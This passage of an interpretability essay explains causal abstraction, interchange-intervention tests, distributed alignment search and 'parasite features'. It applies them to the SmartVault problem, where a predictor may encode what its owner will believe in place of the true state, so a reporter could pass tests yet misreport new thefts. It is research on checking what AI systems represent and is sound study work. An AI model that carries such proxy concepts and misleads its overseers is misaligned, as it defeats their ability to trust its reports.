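| base (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
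| source (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| base, with h₃ and h₄ from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the base, the first pair is unequal and the second is equal, so the right answer is 0. The source's second pair is unequal. If we set B₂ to 0 in the high-level model while it processes the base, B₁ and B₂ are both 0 and the answer changes to 1. The network's answer also changes to 1, although it gives 0 for both inputs without an intervention.

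We don't have to try every swap. The output depends only on the difference within the first pair, s = h₁ + h₂, and the difference within the second, t = h₃ + h₄:

y = ReLU(|s − t| − 0.99(s + t))

With inputs of 0 and 1, s and t are each 0 or 1. If both are 0, y is 0. If only one is 1, y is 0.01. If both are 1, the expression in brackets is −1.98, so y is 0 again. The high-level model gives the same answer in all four cases, and a swap can only turn one of these cases into another.

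This works only because we take the swapped values from real inputs. If we set h₁ and h₂ both to 1 and the other two to 0, the map for B₁ gives "equal", so the answer should be 1. But y is then 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network's answer is 0. No input produces these hidden values, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive, so the translation has to exclude such states.

### Variables spread over several neurons

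Engineers designed this network so that each variable would have its own neurons, but training rarely produces anything so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes whether two inputs are both true. Its two hidden values are the inputs (1 for true and 0 for false) rotated by 20 degrees:

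h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. If we swap the first variable from the source (true, true) into the base (false, true), the high-level model's answer becomes "true". The network's hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Swapping h₁ alone gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false".

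If we first undo the rotation, the two hidden states become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the first state's first coordinate with the second's gives (1, 1). When we rotate this back, we get (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, which is "true". So the network does have the variable, but along a direction that combines both neurons.

In distributed alignment search, engineers find such a rotation by training. They choose a high-level model, a layer of the network, and the number of rotated coordinates that each variable gets. For each base b and source s, they then do the following:

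1. Run the network on both inputs and multiply the two hidden states by a rotation matrix R.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for the chosen variable with the source's.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model, and call its output y*(b, s).

The training objective is to choose the R that minimises

the sum over all pairs (b, s) of −log p(y*(b, s))

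where p is the probability that the network gives an output after the swap. The procedure adjusts R by gradient descent and leaves the network's own weights alone. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, it is just ordinary accuracy. If every variable scores 1 over all possible swaps, then, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, every intervention has the same effect in both models.

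Geiger and colleagues trained a simple network on the two-pair task until it made no mistakes, then tested whether it compares each pair separately. They found a rotation with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, but no constructive abstraction that used sets of neurons directly, so the rotation was necessary.

They also got 100 percent accuracy in a second experiment, with a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ in a single word, and the high-level model has a yes-or-no variable for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". They could split the representation they had located for this variable into a representation of each word, so the network had represented both words together without working out the relation between them at that point. In the two-pair network, they could not split the variables for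 sameness into representations of the separate objects. Accuracy was 100 percent in both cases, so it doesn't show on its own whether a network has represented a relation or only the things being related.

Later versions of the method require fewer manual choices. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended it to Alpaca, a language model, and replaced the fixed number of coordinates per variable with a learned mask of numbers between 0 and 1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version that adds a set of coordinates for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

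According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers in 2025 used linear maps to locate variables for arithmetic, abstract reasoning, sentence structure, and which property belongs to which object. Geiger and colleagues emphasize a 2025 finding by Huang and colleagues that such variables help predict a model's behaviour on new versions of a task. For example, if the task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, a new version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

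### The referent as the part we can swap

These tests suggest a standard for what a concept refers to. The person's causal model is the high-level model, and "the diamond is there" is one of its variables. The concept refers to the part of the machine's state that has the effects her model predicts when we swap it between runs. This resembles Lewis's definition of a term by its place in a theory, except that the theory describes the effects of interventions, and engineers can check those claims in the machine.

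In the machine with four variables, 15 pairs of functions fitted the owner's theory of "diamond present" and "camera honest". This standard leaves only one of them, because she also believes that some actions don't move her diamond:

1. Breaking the seal doesn't move it. When the stone is on the pedestal and the seal is intact, all 15 candidates give "present". If we set e to "broken" and change nothing else, the right candidate must still give "present". Only 3 pairs pass.
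2. Switching the camera to a live picture doesn't move it. As we saw earlier, the switch replaces a recording of the diamond with a picture of an empty pedestal. All 3 remaining candidates then give "not present", so the right one must have given "not present" before the switch. Only one pair passes, and it is the correct one.

The concept's referent is then a and b together, which record where the stone was at midnight and whether it has changed place since. The machine stores only the ingredients, as in the experiment with the two words, but swapping them still has the effects the owner's model predicts. To run these tests, though, we have to know that setting e means breaking the seal and that setting c means switching the camera.

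We can also test the most troublesome rival, the owner's own conclusion. Suppose engineers stage two thefts, one in the open and one hidden by a perfect fake. The diamond is gone in both, so copying the value of "the diamond is there" from the open theft into the faked one should change nothing, and the picture should still show a diamond. If the engineers have instead located the part of the network that fixes what the picture shows, and with it her conclusion, the swap will produce a picture of an empty pedestal, and this candidate fails. But the test works only if the engineers know that the second video contains a theft. If they label it "diamond there, camera honest", as she would, her model predicts an empty pedestal after the swap, and the wrong candidate passes.

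We also have to decide how far engineers may re-describe the machine's state before they look for the variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow re-description and define "implements" relative to a chosen class of re-descriptions, such as rotations. They consider a second circuit for the two-pair task that stores whether the first pair is equal and then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It doesn't store whether the second pair is equal, but we can recover this, because the second pair is equal exactly when the two stored values agree. To set the recovered variable to "unequal", we have to rewrite the mechanism for the answer, not just fix one value, so that the answer is "same" exactly when the first pair is unequal.

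Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the two-step method. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that it implements the method, but they argue that not every implementation is a good explanation, because a good one should also predict what the system will do with new inputs. In any case, the test needs some limit on how the network can be re-described. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without one, almost any network passes the test for any algorithm.

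### When the high-level model is partly false

An exact match is too much to ask if the owner has any false beliefs about causes. *Causal Abstraction* defines a graded version, approximate abstraction, which requires three choices:

- a measure of how far the translated low-level result is from the high-level one
- a probability for each intervention
- a way to sum up the distances in one number, such as their average

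Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case in which we score each match 1 and each mismatch 0 and average the scores. We then use a threshold to decide whether the abstraction is good enough.

For example, suppose that the low-level model adds whole numbers and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. We translate from low to high by rounding down to a multiple of ten. The low-level model computes 17 + 15 = 32, which rounds down to 30, but the high-level model computes 10 + 10 = 20. The results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error over those 100 pairs is 4.5. In 2019, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed using the largest error instead, which here is 10.

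Approximate abstraction works better for the lock and the alarm than comparing inferences did. By average differences between conditional probabilities, P was slightly closer to the owner's "gone" than Y was. Approximate abstraction instead compares what happens when we set each variable to "gone" or "alerted". In the owner's model, the alarm then sounds with probability 0.80. The probability differs from this by 0.45 for Y and by 0.72 for P, so Y is closer, even though the owner is wrong about employees who silence the alarm.

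The choice between an average and a worst case matters more for rare thefts. In the earlier example with four cases, one video in a hundred contained an undetectable fake. If we draw the base and the source independently at these rates, 98 percent of swaps involve no such fake (0.99 × 0.99). A candidate that goes wrong only when one is involved would have an interchange intervention accuracy of at least 98 percent, but its worst-case error would be as large as possible. Engineers can make fakes more probable in the test, but only the kinds they can stage.

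Even when we know exactly where a model and a machine disagree, it may be unclear which of them to call mistaken. The two-pair network is exact for inputs of 0 and 1, but it also accepts other numbers. If the numbers in the first pair differ by 200 and those in the second by 1, both pairs are unequal, so the answer should be "same". The network computes 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01 and outputs "different". By the formula for y, it outputs "different" whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other.

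We could say that the network compares the pairs for sameness and occasionally makes mistakes, which is only an approximate abstraction. We could also give an exact abstraction, on which it computes without error whether one difference is more than 199 times the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss this kind of choice because nothing in a system can misrepresent anything unless we sometimes prefer a less accurate description. They suggest that we might prefer the simpler description if it predicts better in general, or if a larger system treats the deviations as errors and corrects them.

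## Does passing the interchange test show that the concept is there?

Before swapping values between runs, engineers use an alignment map to re-describe the network's internal state. The maps so far have been simple, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues' proof that almost any network can pass the test for any algorithm depends on allowing any map, however complicated.

### The theorem

The map must be reversible, so that each re-described state corresponds to exactly one state of the network, and it must treat each layer separately. The swapped values must come from real runs. Take any network and any algorithm that gives the same answers. Sutter and colleagues prove that some such map gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, provided that:

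1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a numbered list. Sentences and digital images meet this condition.
2. Two different inputs never lead to the same hidden state in any layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's values makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
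5. The network answers correctly for every input.

The second and third assumptions are the strongest. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely meet the second before training if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

We can see how the proof works in an invented network that predicts whether a picture will show an empty pedestal. Its two inputs are whether there has been a theft and whether it is raining, each coded as 1 or 0. Two hidden neurons copy the inputs, and the network answers "empty" if the theft neuron is above 0.5, so it ignores the rain. A roundabout algorithm for the same task first computes V, which is 1 if exactly one of theft and rain is true. It then answers "empty" if exactly one of V and rain is true. This always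 gives the right answer because the rain cancels out.

Suppose the base is a dry day without a theft and the source is a rainy day without a theft. V is 1 in the source, and putting this value into the base makes the algorithm output "empty". To pass the test, the network must also output "empty" after the swap, although it outputs "not empty" for each input without the swap.

We number the four inputs from 0 to 3 and let the map rewrite the hidden state for input n as the pair (n, n). The dry day becomes (0, 0) and the rainy day (1, 1). Replacing the dry day's first number with the rainy day's gives (1, 0). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for, and we choose the state (5, 0). The first neuron is now above 0.5, so the network answers "empty". There are 12 mixed pairs like this, and we can choose a suitable state for each by first working out what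 the algorithm would answer. We compute V ourselves and build the result into the map, while the network never computes it.

The general proof follows the same steps for each layer in turn:

1. List the hidden states that the layer can reach without a swap at that layer. There are countably many, because there are countably many inputs.
2. Re-describe these states so that each coordinate has a different value for every state. Any single coordinate then identifies the complete state, so we can work out the value of any of the algorithm's variables from the coordinate we assigned to it.
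3. A swap combines coordinates from different states. From the combination, we can work out which value came from the source, what the base was, and therefore what the algorithm would answer.
4. Let the combination stand for some hidden state that is not on the list and that makes the rest of the network give this answer. There are uncountably many such states, so we never run out.
5. Extend the map to all the remaining states and go on to the next layer.

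This relies on the unlimited precision of real numbers. On a computer, a single 16-bit number can label only 65,536 inputs, so to label more, the map would have to spread each label over several numbers.

### Newman's argument again

The construction is close to the one Max Newman used against Russell.

| Newman | Sutter and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Give each member of the structure an object of its own. | Give each hidden state its own label in every coordinate. |
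| Define a relation that holds between two objects exactly when the structure requires it. | Let each swapped combination stand for a state that gives the answer the algorithm requires. |
| The objects then have the structure. | The swaps then have the effects that the algorithm predicts. |
| This needs only enough objects. | This needs enough hidden states for every answer, and a network that already answers correctly. |

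Newman could define any relation he liked, but an engineer can't change how the network computes its answer from a hidden state. She has to find hidden states that already produce the required answers, so the third assumption is necessary. The fifth assumption makes the theorem resemble Ketland's result about Ramsey sentences more than Newman's original argument. An algorithm that gives wrong answers fails the test, just as a theory with false observational consequences fails, but the test doesn't distinguish between algorithms that give the right answers.

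### What trained maps found

An existence proof doesn't show whether engineers would ever find such a map. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. One leaves the neurons as they are, one is linear and amounts to a rotation, and one is a reversible neural network that can bend the space of hidden states.

The first experiment used the two-pair task and a three-layer network. With linear maps, the variables for "the pair is equal" were easy to find in the early layers and much harder to find in the third. Earlier work had found the same pattern, which suggested where in the network the variables were. The pattern disappeared with non-linear maps, which were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. A non-linear map also reached more than 80 percent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

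Every kind of map scored about 50 percent on one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and works out the answer from there. Sutter and colleagues found that the hidden states seem to encode the first object, and they suspect that their reversible network was too small to use it. Training may therefore fail to find a map even when one must exist.

Their other task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a single inner variable for whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the answer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn this task. With random weights, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. The fully trained models with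 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task, also matched it, though less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training squeezes the hidden states of these small models together, which makes the information harder to reach.

The theorem does not cover networks that fail the task, but its proof suggests why they can pass the interchange test. Swapping values between two different inputs can create a state that the network would never reach by itself. The map determines that state, so it can supply a right answer that the network could not have produced.

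Sutter and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma. If engineers allow only linear maps, they may miss concepts that the network encodes non-linearly. For example, there is evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. If they allow more complicated maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers had the same dispute about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's state, and never settled it.

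### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, describes how a linear map can also pass the test for a feature that the network doesn't use.

In their thought experiment, a language model correctly matches verbs to the number of the subject, so that "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. An absurd hypothesis about the new model would be that the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural.

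Suppose the hidden state is a pair of numbers. The first is the extra neuron, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The second controls the verb, which is plural if the number is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so their states are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). For any linear map, swapping one coordinate has the effect

new state = base + [r · (source − base)] × w

where r is the direction the map reads from and w is the direction it writes to. The map can be any invertible one, so we may choose r = (1, 0), which reads the gender, and w = (1, 1), which also changes the verb. If the base is "the man" and the source is "the woman", r · (source − base) is 2, and the new state is (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1). The verb becomes plural. The swap seems to confirm the absurd hypothesis, although nothing in the network connects the extra neuron to the verb.

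The illusion is harder to produce with a rotation, which has to read and write along the same direction. If that direction is halfway between the two neurons, the swap gives (0, 0), which is exactly on the boundary. If the extra neuron had the values −3 and +3 instead, the swap would give (0, 2), and the verb would be plural. So a rotation can also produce the illusion if the inputs are far enough apart.

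Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two kinds, with an unrelated steering direction, which changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always join the two if there is a single write strength large enough for swaps between inputs of different kinds to push every state past the threshold where the output changes, but small enough that swaps between inputs of the same kind don't push any state past it. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

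They then looked for parasite features in real models. In the gender-to-verb task, they trained a map in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using 400 pairs of sentences, to make a feminine subject produce a plural verb. Their maps rotate the hidden state and then apply a linear map to just two coordinates, so they are only slightly more flexible than rotations. On 50 held-out pairs, these maps had a strong effect, which was stronger and more consistent than the effect of rotations alone. In GPT-2 Medium, however, rotations did as well as the more flexible maps. At their best, they multiplied the relative odds of the verb that the false hypothesis predicts by about 12.

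The second task is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender decides verb number. To add 27 and 64, a model might compute a variable for whether to carry a one. If we replace its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 91 to 81. A published benchmark had proposed this variable for Llama 3.1 8B, which gets more than 99 percent of such sums right. Rotations had failed to find it, but the slightly more flexible maps passed the test.

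Sutter, Yao and colleagues give three reasons to think that what they found is a parasite:

- When they removed the two dimensions the map had found, the model still got 98.8 percent of sums right, against 99.1 percent without the removal. Removing random pairs of dimensions left an average of 99.12 percent.
- When they moved hidden states around in these two dimensions, the inputs with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other.
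- They could train the same kind of map to make the carry variable add or subtract any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6 percent every time.

I think the last point matters most. If "the carry adds 7" also passes the test, passing is poor evidence that the carry adds 10.

The removal result is weaker evidence, because language models can compensate for missing parts, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that the model may still have a real carry variable in some non-linear form.

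Their definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, but they describe independence only informally. They offer two signs of it: the directions stand for unrelated things, such as gender and verb number, or the directions don't interact in the network's computation. We can apply the first sign to English grammar because we know how it works. If a machine's variable was one we had no word for, we would not know whether a connection was spurious or something the machine had discovered.

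Other researchers had described a similar illusion in 2024, in which the discriminative direction has no effect on the output. Critics replied that using such a direction isn't necessarily a mistake, since a real feature may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept this, and base their argument on the lack of any causal relation between the two directions.

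### Simpler maps and new inputs

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, which rules out the construction in the 2025 theorem. Limiting maps to rotations also makes parasites rarer. But the limit needs a justification, and Sutter and colleagues can offer only a partial one. As the largest Pythia model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose along with the model's own performance, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start. This suggests that the linear maps find something real, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. They recommend deciding case by case whether there is reason to expect a linear encoding.

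Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that questions about which computation a system implements are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. This approach works well for the map in the 2025 theorem, because that map is a table of answers for known inputs and has no entry for new ones. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on sentences with one set of names, and accuracy was low on sentences with other names. When the training and test sentences used the same names, the maps did generalise to new sentences, and Sutter and colleagues don't know why.

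Testing whether a map generalises is less effective at detecting parasites. In another task, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map so that swapping a sentence's topic between entertainment and food would change whether a language model called the sentence positive or negative. The sentences were like "The concert was impressive and rewarding". With nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, swapping the topic still made the target word 37 times more probable relative to the other word. The parasite generalised because the direction that separates food from entertainment also works for new foods.

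So new inputs are useful only if they separate the hypothesis from its rivals. Suppose engineers stage all their thefts on Tuesdays, and the predictor's state includes the date. A map could read "Tuesday" and write to whatever controls the picture, and it would pass the test on any number of new Tuesdays. It would fail on a theft staged on a Wednesday, but the engineers would include one only if they thought of the rival hypothesis or happened to vary the conditions enough.

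### Removing the feature, and blocks that keep their meaning

We could also require that the network needs the feature. If removing a candidate feature doesn't change the network's answers, the candidate is probably not part of the computation. This requirement counts against the carry-one feature, with the caveat about compensation. But it doesn't help when the network doesn't perform the task, as with gender and verbs.

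Plotting the hidden states is another check. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map for real subject-verb agreement, singular subjects were in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects were in the region that produces plural ones. For a parasite, an input's position does not predict the output until someone swaps a value. So far, they have applied this check to features with two values and maps that use two dimensions. We don't know how well it works for a concept spread over hundreds of dimensions.

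Another reply is to start with a method that provably recovers the right parts of a representation, so that engineers don't have to search over maps. Some methods recover groups of coordinates, or blocks, but not the coordinates inside each block. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that a change of description preserves the blocks' causal meaning, for every possible set of concepts built on them, exactly when it rearranges values only within blocks, apart from a possible final reordering of the coordinates. The reordering is allowed only if we keep track of which coordinates belong to which block.

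One of their counterexamples applies to the vault. Suppose one variable records whether the diamond is there (1) or gone (0), and another records whether the camera is honest (1) or not (0). We keep the camera variable but replace the diamond variable with one that records whether the two differ (1) or match (0). No information is lost, but the two concepts no longer have separate places in the machine, because we need both variables to work out whether the diamond is there. We also can't set the diamond to "gone" by giving a variable a fixed value. We have to copy the camera's value into the new variable, because 0 differs from the camera's value exactly when that value is 1.

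This result limits what can count as the same concept after a re-description, but it assumes that we already have the blocks and know which is which. Methods that recover blocks typically leave their order open, so they don't identify which block is the diamond and which is the camera. Zaghw and colleagues assume that this correspondence is known and moves with the blocks. Their guarantee also covers all concepts at once, so a change that mixes blocks may still preserve the particular concept we care about. They tested the idea only in a small artificial experiment, where interventions transferred between two separately trained networks kept approximately the same effects.

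### The test in the vault

In the SmartVault, the output that engineers match is the predicted video. Two different algorithms could predict it. One works out whether the diamond is there and whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and computes the video from both. The other works out what the owner will believe about the diamond and generates a video that would make her believe it. If both always give the right video, the theorem implies that unrestricted maps can match either one perfectly to the same predictor. The owner therefore can't learn from the test whether the variable inside the predictor is "the diamond is there" or "she will believe the diamond is there".

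With restricted maps, the answer depends on who labels the runs, as it did with the two staged thefts. Suppose there are three runs: a safe diamond, an open theft, and a theft hidden by a perfect fake. Suppose also that two parts of the predictor are easy to swap: D, which records where the diamond is, and P, which fixes what the picture shows. P agrees with what the owner would conclude. Swapping D gives the same video as swapping P in six of the nine possible pairings of a base with a source, and a different video in the other three.

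| Base | Source | Video after swapping D | Video after swapping P | True labels predict | The owner's labels predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe diamond | hidden theft | empty pedestal | diamond | empty pedestal | diamond |
| open theft | hidden theft | empty pedestal | diamond | empty pedestal | diamond |
| hidden theft | open theft | diamond | empty pedestal | diamond | empty pedestal |

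With true labels, D passes all nine swaps and P fails three. With labels from someone who watches the video, P passes all nine and D fails three. If the tests include no hidden thefts, both D and P pass every swap.

Even with true labels, P would score about 99 percent if engineers sampled the runs at their natural frequencies, because hidden thefts are rare.

The other checks don't exclude P, because the predictor uses P to produce the picture, so P is not a parasite. If we removed P, the predictor would get the videos wrong, and setting P has the same effect on every new video. P would also look better than D on a plot of the kind that exposed the carry-one feature. Each run would be on the side of P that matches its picture, whereas a run with a hidden theft is on the "gone" side of D although its picture shows a diamond.

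Engineers can exclude P by staging hidden thefts and labelling them correctly. But suppose the predictor also has a direction Q for whether an observer who knew all the staged tricks would conclude that the diamond is there. Q agrees with D on every staged run, so a linear map could read from Q and write to D, and every swap would have the right effect on the video. The reporter uses only the part of the map that reads, so it would report that the diamond is safe whenever a thief used a new trick. A rotation would make this mismatch easier to detect, because it reads and writes along a single direction.

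The test could also cover more than the video. If the predictor forecasts what a jeweller will report after inspecting the stone, swapping D from a safe run into a hidden theft should change that forecast, and swapping P should not. The reports would also provide labels for thefts that nobody staged. But they would introduce a new rival to D, the variable for what the jeweller will say, which differs from D whenever a thief can fool or bribe the jeweller.
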